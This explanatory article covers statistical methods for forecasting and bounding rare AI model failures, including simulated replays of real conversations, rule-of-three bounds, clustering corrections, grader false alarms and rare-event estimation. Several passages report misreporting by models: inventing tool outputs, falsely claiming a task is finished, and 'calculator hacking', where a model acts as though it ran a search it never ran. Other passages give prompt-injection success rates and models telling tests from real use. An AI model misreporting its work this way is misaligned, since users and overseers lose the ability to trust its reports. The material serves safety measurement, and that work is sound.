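1. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
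2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers fix a definition and a grader for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

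Williams and colleagues tested the method on four of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were problems with the content of replies, such as harassment or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

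They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made from real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These tests resemble a red-team review because the prompts were chosen to produce failures. The table shows GPT-5.1's failure rates on these tests and in use.

| Behaviour of GPT-5.1 | Challenging Prompts | In use, per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
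| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 | about 420 |
| Unsafe answers on self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | about 1,300 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | about 120 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 4.1% | 19.7 | about 210 |

No single factor converts test rates into rates in use, because the ratio between them ranges from about 120 to 1,300 across failures. The tests are also a poor guide to which failures are common in use. Unsafe answers on self-harm and disallowed sexual content occurred at similar rates on the difficult prompts, but disallowed sexual content was about ten times as common in use.

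From one model to the next, a failure can also become more common in tests but less common in use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the Challenging Prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in use. A developer who relied on the tests would have expected more of this failure after release, whereas the simulation correctly predicted a fall.

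For the content failures that both methods covered, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors were on extremist content, where the tests recorded no failures for any model and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation was better in every comparison, but the difference between 92% and 54% overstates its usual advantage.

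### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the forecast rates. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size would put the forecast at 15 or about 7. This is more precise than a rating category that spans a factor of ten, and far more precise than the label "rare".

Some forecasts were much worse. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At 10 million replies a day, the forecast would mean 170 cases and the observed rate 3,520. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

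To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations it had already had in real use. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference in the failure rate had to come from the simulated environment. This difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect it arose mainly because their test software differed from the live service's software, which they have since corrected.

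Assuming that a new model will fail as often as the previous one is a surprisingly accurate way to forecast its failure rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score across all 20 was no better. Many behaviours had hardly changed between the two models, so the old rate was already close. The simulation was more useful when the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it came closer for 8 of those 11 behaviours. One of these was lying about tools, which rose from 65 cases per 100,000 replies to 207, compared with a forecast of 198.

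Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The published forecasts are therefore a fair test of prediction, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

The results also apply only to the conversations that OpenAI sampled. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, programming tools, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A forecast based on the remaining conversations might be badly wrong for a bank that gives the model thousands of documents. It will also miss new uses, since people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor. A random sample may be too small to measure very rare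 failures, and OpenAI does not expect to measure any that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The method makes models much less likely to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a record came from a test or from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It gave that label to about 99% or more of the records in each group of conventional tests.

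The audit for new kinds of failure has been tested less. It would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, which was the only significant new misbehaviour Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Because calculator hacking was fairly common, this one case doesn't show how well the audit detects rare failures.

Replaying conversations is harder when the model acts as an agent, as in the cybersecurity incidents. An agent might edit files or send requests to other computers, and an unreleased model could do real damage by repeating those actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra information,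 the third model picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, records of earlier tool responses and other material.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot usually see users' private conversations with a developer's models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free use of older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had newer models write the last reply in each.

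Estimates from WildChat were rougher but still useful. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing GPT-5.1 with WildChat also produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations took place before that failure existed.

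WildChat was much less reliable for failures that mostly occur when a model uses tools or works through a long task. For six such behaviours, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they poorly represented an agent that works for hours on a company's software.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that ranking models by how often they misbehave in ordinary conversations can give much the same order as ranking them with a red-team method. They ranked 15 models from four developers by the share of WildChat replies in which a GPT-5.4 judge flagged a problem. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, the public version of the auditing tool that Anthropic used to recreate its incidents. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 models, 53 were in the same order on both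 measures.

One explanation is that models that behave well in everyday conversations also tend to behave well in high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults such as inventing facts or agreeing to too much. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious failures. A model with a good overall rank can also do badly in particular situations. For example, Sonnet 4.6 did much better than Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's scenarios and worse in the next.

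## How many trials does a count need?

A test on a random sample of real requests can still miss a rare failure by chance, and the risk depends on how many requests the testers try. Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials all go well is:

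chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n

If the failure rate is 1%, testers have a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials and a 5% chance in 300. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, they have a 97% chance of seeing none in 300. A run with no failures can therefore rule out high failure rates but not low ones.

The usual way to draw the line is to find the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for small medical trials:

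(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This p is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate that remains compatible with the count at that level of confidence.

| Clean trials | Exact bound | Rule of three | Failures a day at the bound, with 100 million uses |
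|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 1 million |
| 2,000 | 0.1497% | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% | 200 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the testers knew beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

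*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so the upper bound on the failure rate of a model that passes them all is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass them all 59% of the time. Kaur recommends that developers publish the bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

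The last row of the table matches the lowest ceiling in Anthropic's April card, "less than 0.0002%". That ceiling can describe the completions that the monitor examined without any statistics, but claiming that the model's underlying rate is that low takes about 1.5 million trials with no failures, and more if the monitor found any. One failure raises the 3 in the rule to 4.7 and the number of trials needed to about 2.4 million. Two failures raise the 3 to 6.3, and ten raise it to 17.

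### What a zero depends on

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers would notice any failure that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a drug trial found none, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If red-team reviewers catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n.

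Williams and colleagues allowed for the chance that their audit would miss rare kinds of misbehaviour when they searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new ones. They assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could be 95% confident of catching every new kind that occurred in at least 0.0029% of conversations, or about 20 times in the sample. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.0004%, about a seventh of that.

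An upper bound also gives little information about the likely rate, and converting it to a frequency category can mislead. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after the drug went on sale. If none of 2,000 trial patients had the side effect, the upper bound is 1 in 667, which is "uncommon" on the EMA's scale, but the true rate might be 1 in 100,000, which is "very rare". A larger trial would have put the same side effect in a rarer category. A red-team report that converted its bounds into words would have the same problem, so "0 in 2,000, upper bound 0.15%" is a better entry than "uncommon".

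### Exact intervals and the Jeffreys adjustment

When testers do see failures, an exact binomial 95% interval gives both an upper and a lower limit on the failure rate. The upper limit is the rate at which testers would have a 2.5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more.

Two results in Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 show how wide such intervals can be. The test used prompt injections from public red-teaming competitions. When a safety classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls the attack success rates for the two models "comparable".

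| | Fable 5.1 answered | Older model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 4 in 5,471 runs | 1 in 1,653 runs |
| Observed rate | 0.073% | 0.060% |
| Exact 95% interval | 0.02–0.19% | 0.002–0.34% |
| Jeffreys estimate | 0.082% | 0.091% |
| Jeffreys 95% interval | 0.02–0.17% | 0.007–0.28% |

These counts show no sign that the two models differ in vulnerability. The older model answered 23% of the runs, so if the two were equally vulnerable, it would account for 1.2 of the five successful attacks on average, and it had one. But the counts don't show that the rates are equal either. An exact interval for the ratio of the older model's rate to Fable 5.1's runs from about one-sixtieth to about eight, so the older model could be about eight times as vulnerable as Fable 5.1 or far less vulnerable.

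The two models were also tested on different mixes of tasks. The older model accounted for about half of the programming runs but under 10% of the runs that involved computer use or other tools. Most of the successful attacks were in computer use, so even a clear difference between the two rates might have come from the tasks.

The table's Jeffreys estimate adds half a failure and half a clean trial to the results. With K failures in N trials, it is:

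estimated rate = (K + 1/2) ÷ (N + 1)

Williams and colleagues adjusted their counts this way because they wanted to compare forecasts with observed rates as ratios, and a ratio is useless when either rate is zero. The adjustment comes from Bayesian statistics, where an analyst starts with a range of plausible rates and updates it with the data. The starting range here is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, a standard choice when there is little prior information. The middle 95% of the updated distribution is the Jeffreys interval. It is usually a little narrower than the exact interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage and so tends to be too wide.

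After 2,000 clean trials, the Jeffreys estimate is 0.025%, a sixth of the upper bound from the rule of three. It is lower because it is a best guess rather than a limit. When there are no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the starting range. Laplace smoothing, which adds a whole failure and a whole clean trial, would double it to 0.05%.

The adjustment reverses the order of the two models in the table. The older model has the lower observed rate but the higher Jeffreys estimate, because an extra half failure raises the estimate more in a smaller sample. If such a small change can reverse a ranking, there is little evidence for the ranking.

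Comparing two models' failure rates usually takes many more trials than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to put a 95% upper bound of 1% on a failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails in 0.5% of trials and one that fails in 1%, testers need about 3,700 trials of each model. For rates a hundred times lower, they would need roughly 370,000 of each.

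### Repeated attempts on one scenario

All these calculations assume independent trials, but attempts on the same scenario share its task, wording and weak points. If one attempt succeeds, the next is more likely to succeed. Treating such repeats as independent evidence is a mistake ecologists call pseudoreplication. A botanist who examines 50 squares in one meadow learns a lot about that meadow but much less about meadows in general.

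Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of trials ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same scenario. Attempts on the same scenario always give the same result when ρ is 1, and are no more alike than attempts on different scenarios when ρ is 0. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a confidence interval widens by a factor of about the square root of the design effect.

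The loss can be large even when the correlation is moderate. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers from AI models to each of 120 prompts, for a total of 2,400. The correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the effective sample size was 407. The loss is more extreme in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice whose questions come in groups of about 45 that share the same rule, with a correlation of about 0.9. The test is therefore worth only about 130 independent questions, and its margin of error is 7.5 percentage points rather than the 1.2 calculated by treating every question as independent.

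A much smaller correlation can matter when testers repeat each scenario many times. In the September computer-use test, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. They succeeded five times against Opus 5, always in the same scenario. A standard estimate of ρ from these counts is about 0.02, but with 200 attempts per scenario the design effect is about 5, so the 2,800 attempts provide about as much information as 560 independent ones. Two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, in different scenarios. Anthropic concludes that the difference between five and two is indistinguishable from noise, and the clustering strengthens that conclusion.

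Adding scenarios is much more useful than repeating the same ones. If ρ is 0.1, 2,000 attempts have an effective size of about 340 when spread over 40 scenarios and about 1,430 when spread over 400. With 40 scenarios, no number of repeats could raise the effective size above 400.

Kaur warns against using the effective sample size in an exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. This is also a reason not to put it straight into the rule of three. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate and assumes those rates follow a beta distribution. The upper bound for 2,000 clean attempts in 40 scenarios depends greatly on the method.

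| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 0.15% |
| ρ = 0.1, beta-binomial model | 0.43% |
| ρ = 0.1, effective size in the rule of three | 0.88% |
| Every scenario always fails or never fails | 7.2% |

A clean run contains no information about ρ, because every scenario gave the same result. Testers must take ρ from an earlier test that had some failures, or report the bound for several values of ρ. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded in the 2,826 programming requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in one test. If those requests were independent, the bound would be 0.11%, but they came from at most 40 scenarios, so the true bound is probably higher. Standard corrections for clustering become unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) gives a usual minimum of about 50, which is more than either of Anthropic's two tests had.

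Clustering matters if the 40 scenarios are meant to represent a wider range of tasks, and testers then cannot count every repeat in full. They can do so if they only care about those 40 scenarios. In its statistical framework for AI tests, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalised accuracy.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 harmful prompts. The exact interval for the share of prompts is 0.33 to 3.09%. Users would care about the share of responses, since those are what they receive, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2%.

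The independent unit can be larger still when a human attacker adapts. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, Kaur counts them as one trial, because a second expert starting from scratch might take a completely different route. Developers seldom publish enough detail for readers to make any of these corrections. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count and an exact denominator, and none with a measure of correlation.

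### When false alarms outnumber failures

A grader's mistakes can outnumber the real failures in a count, however many trials there are. Suppose a model fails in 1 of 100,000 transcripts, and a grader catches 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts. A million transcripts would give roughly these results:

| | Failures | Harmless transcripts | Total |
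|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags about 0.1% of transcripts, which is 100 times the true failure rate. Grading ten million transcripts would not help, because the grader would flag about 90 real failures along with 10,000 false alarms.

Dividing the flag rate by the share of failures caught, as in the rough correction for Anthropic's monitor, ignores false alarms. A fuller correction starts from the two sources of flags:

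flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.001009 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.00001, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for AI graders. Testers estimate the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate from a calibration set, which contains examples that both people and the grader have judged. The confidence interval then has to include the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test.

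The correction works well for common outcomes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the grader marks 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 calibration examples are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. For rare failures, the corrected rate depends on a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. If the false-alarm rate in the example were really 0.9 per 1,000, and the testers kept the same flag rate, the corrected failure rate would be 12 times as high. If it were 1.1 per 1,000, the corrected rate would be negative.

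Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough is usually impossible. Reducing its standard error to half the true failure rate would require checking about 40 million harmless transcripts. Real calibration sets are far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set. Even if it had made no mistakes on those pairs, we could have concluded from the rule of three only that its false-alarm rate was below about 3%.

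Even if the testers knew the false-alarm rate exactly, chance would still spoil the estimate. The number of flags in a million transcripts typically varies by about 60 in either direction, and only nine of those flags are real failures. One batch could therefore give a corrected rate of zero and the next a rate several times too high.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, suggests checking the correction's denominator, sensitivity minus false-alarm rate, before trusting the result. When this value is small, the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the raw one. The value can also differ between models. For one grader, it was 0.09 on biology answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. If testers calibrate a grader on one model and reuse the result for a second, they can confidently conclude that the worse model is better. Even a high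 value is not enough when failures are rare. The correction fails in the example above, although the value there is an excellent 0.899.

The design effect also applies to repeated judgements of the same item, as in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), so running the grader five times may add little information beyond a single run.

A more practical solution is for people to read the 1,009 flagged transcripts. If the readers made no mistakes, this would leave nine confirmed failures. It still wouldn't show how many failures are among the 998,991 transcripts that the grader passed.

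### Sort first, then count

Two-stage sampling deals with both problems, and gives quick ratings a useful role. In the first stage, a model or a person gives every transcript a quick rating, which sorts the transcripts into groups. In the second, careful reviewers take a random sample from every group, including the one rated clean, and count the failures. They then weight each group by its share of all transcripts:

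estimated rate = sum over groups of (share of transcripts × failure rate in the group's sample)

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses automatic scores to sort items into groups, but calculates the averages from human judgements alone. Poor quick ratings therefore make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

Suppose a team has 100,000 transcripts and enough time to check 1,000 carefully.

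| Quick rating | Transcripts | Checked | Failures found | Rate in sample | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 500 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 150 |
| Unclear | 4,500 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 90 |
| Clean | 95,000 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 66 | | 240 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.24%. This estimate weights the transcripts because the team checked 40% of the suspicious ones but only about 0.5% of the clean ones. Without the weights, the team would have reported 66 failures in 1,000 transcripts, or 6.6%, which is more than 27 times as high.

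A simple random sample needs no weights, but it is inefficient when failures are rare, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes. If the true rate is 0.24%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain 2.4 failures on average, and about 9% of such samples would contain none. The team got 66 failures to study by sorting first.

But sorting does not guarantee enough failures. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers tested an automated scanner by checking up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They wanted 100 confirmed violations but struggled to find that many, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

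The largest uncertainty in the example comes from the clean group, where the team checked 500 transcripts and found no failures. The rule of three puts the upper bound on that group's failure rate at 0.6%, or 570 failures in 95,000 transcripts. That is more than twice the estimate for the other two groups combined. A single failure in the clean sample would have represented 190 transcripts and raised the total estimate from 240 to 430. If the team checked 3,000 clean transcripts and again found no failures, the upper bound for that group would fall to about 95 failures.

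## What can be done when a failure is too rare to count?

A safety test may use a few thousand prompts, while a popular model can receive billions of requests a day. If a model fails once in 10 million requests, a test with 5,000 prompts will almost certainly find no failures, yet a billion requests would produce about 100. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 5,000 prompts would rule out only rates above about 0.06%.

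Larger tests soon become impractical. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that measuring a rate of one in a billion with a standard error of 10% would take about 100 billion trials. Researchers have therefore adapted methods that physicists and engineers use for rare events. Importance sampling deliberately makes the failure common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Splitting divides the path to a rare failure into more common steps. Tail extrapolation extends a trend among the riskiest prompts.

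Some studies of these methods estimate the failure rate for a single fixed prompt. The answers to that prompt vary only because a model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce a million harmless answers and then a harmful one. Other studies estimate the failure rate across many prompts, which is closer to what a developer needs before release.

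### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw cases from a distribution in which failures are common, and give each case a weight that undoes the change. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an early formulation of the problem for language models, use this formula:

failure rate = average of F(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x), with each x drawn from q

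Here p(x) is the probability of case x in the distribution of interest, and q(x) is its probability in the testers' distribution. F(x) is 1 if the case is a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one request in 100,000 includes a corrupted file, and the model fails on 2% of those requests and no others, so the true failure rate is 1 in 5 million. Testers make 1,000 requests and put a corrupted file in half of them, so each request with a corrupted file has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002. If the model fails on 10 of the 500 requests with corrupted files, the estimate is 10 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 5 million.

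The method works well only if the testers' distribution covers every important way of failing. Suppose the model also fails on one in a million ordinary requests in a way the testers' distribution misses, which makes the true rate six times as high. Only about one test in 2,000 would include such a failure among its 500 ordinary requests, and that test would give an estimate of about 1 in 500, because each ordinary request has a weight of about 2. The other tests would still give estimates of around 1 in 5 million. The average over many tests would be correct, but nearly every test would give an estimate far too low. A grader's false alarm on one ordinary request would also raise the estimate to about 1 in 500.

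Wu and Hilton estimated how often, across random prompts, a small model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They built each prompt by choosing tokens independently, for example from those common in Python code. Their two importance-sampling methods need access to the model's internals because they use its gradients to find which changes to a prompt make the target token more likely.

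Wu and Hilton also tried two methods that do not search for failures. They fit a distribution to the model's activations (the numbers it calculates internally) or to its final scores for each token, then extend that distribution to values that would produce the target token. The better method splits each set of activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Every first part can then be combined with every second part, so 65,000 samples yield about 4 billion artificial ones. If the parts are not independent, the estimate can be badly wrong. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it depends on finding failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a particular output would be practically impossible, although the probability of that output is easy to calculate.

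In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a tiny story-writing model, TinyStories-8M, would produce very hard-to-read text when continuing one fixed prompt, the opening of a children's story. Their method, which needs only the model's answers, cuts a continuation at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result under a rule that favours difficult text. It repeats this many times with different strengths of preference, and a statistical calculation then removes this bias towards difficult text.

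Dorman and colleagues estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude below those that direct sampling could reach, using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples. Some of the lowest estimates changed substantially when they doubled the number of edits, so they consider these likely to be right only to the order of magnitude. The method also produced examples to study. Much of the hardest text was a syllable repeated dozens of times, which the model assigned a fairly high probability.

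Yang and colleagues also estimate rates for one fixed prompt, but their method requires access to the model's parameters. They train a modified copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's probability. This weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences build up. If the copy is 10% less likely than the original to choose each of 50 tokens, the weight is (1 ÷ 0.9)^50, or about 194.

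They tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, two fairly small models. Most events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. For ten events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 answers to come within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including the computation used to train the copy, the method needed only about 1/950 as much computation as direct sampling. For an event that occurred once in about 390 answers, however, training meant that the method needed about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling.

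These events are much simpler than most safety failures. Another method, from Yang and colleagues, steers a model's activations towards harmful answers and then reweights the results. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for harmful answers with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. This is a much smaller reduction, but for a more realistic kind of failure.

### Splitting

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of the successive steps towards it. If 10% of cases reach the first step, 10% of those reach the second, and so on for five steps, the probability of reaching the fifth is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Testers can measure each 10% with a modest sample, provided they can generate enough cases that have reached the previous step.

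Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. For long answers, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets a threshold that 10% of the sample reached.
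3. Make small random changes to those prompts until there are 1,000 again, undoing any change that takes the answer below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the sample reaches the target length, then count how many prompts do.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was 20,000 tokens and the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 33.5% of the last sample reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or roughly 1 in 3,000. The estimate required 3,700 answers. A direct sample of that size would have contained only one or two answers that reached the target.

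Errors in the steps multiply too. If the true probability of each step in the five-step example were 8% instead of 10%, the failure rate would be about 1 in 305,000, roughly a third of the estimated 1 in 100,000. Such errors can arise if the small changes never turn one kind of long answer into another, because the later samples will then include only some of the ways to reach the target.

Splitting also requires a score that rises gradually as the model gets closer to failing. Answer length is ideal for this. But a model either deletes an important file or does not, and Yang and colleagues point out that such events may have no natural measure of progress. Testers would have to invent one, and a poor choice could lead the search away from some failures.

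Eshra and colleagues' method estimates a rate across many prompts and needs only the model's answers, so they could apply it to commercial models. However, the prompts are artificial. A program makes each one by turning 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, using a second, smaller model as a guide. Replacing the smaller model could change the estimate by up to a factor of 100. For example, the estimated rate of highly repetitive answers from Qwen3.8-27B was 5% with one guide and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as "controlled reference measures" rather than rates in real use. The results are most useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

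*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's activations instead of its prompts. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and random prompts as Wu and Hilton, so their estimates also cover many prompts and require access to internals. Their score is the gap between the model's preference for the target token and its preference for the strongest alternative. Since activations are continuous numbers, the program can change them slightly and measure whether the gap narrows. The program draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, and that distribution may be wrong in the tail. It can also reach activations that no real prompt would produce.

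### Tail extrapolation

A prompt can be risky even if the model's first answer is harmless, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Testers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities or estimate it by sampling many answers, so they don't need access to activations or weights.

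The riskiest prompt in a large sample is usually riskier than the riskiest prompt in a small one. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern. If p is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n:

−ln(−ln p) ≈ a + b × ln n

They estimate a and b from the ten riskiest prompts in a test, and extend the line to larger values of n. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the ten riskiest are the top 1%. Suppose the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a failure and the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

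| One prompt in | Has at least this chance of a failure per answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

The exponents of ten in the second column are 6, 4, 2.67 and 1.78, so each is two-thirds of the one before. The forecast is fairly sensitive to the measurements. For example, if the tenth riskiest prompt had a 1 in 200,000 chance, the last entry would be 1 in 190.

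Many slightly risky prompts can together matter as much as one very risky prompt. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure when a model answers every prompt once. To do this, they draw elicitation probabilities (each prompt's chance of producing the failure) from both the measured prompts and the forecast tail.

Most of Jones and colleagues' tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each of 19 substances, a model wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers calculated the probability that each prompt would produce one specific harmful answer. They then used a small group of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a much larger group. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value.

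Across all the settings, which included tests of as few as 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated 72% of the time.

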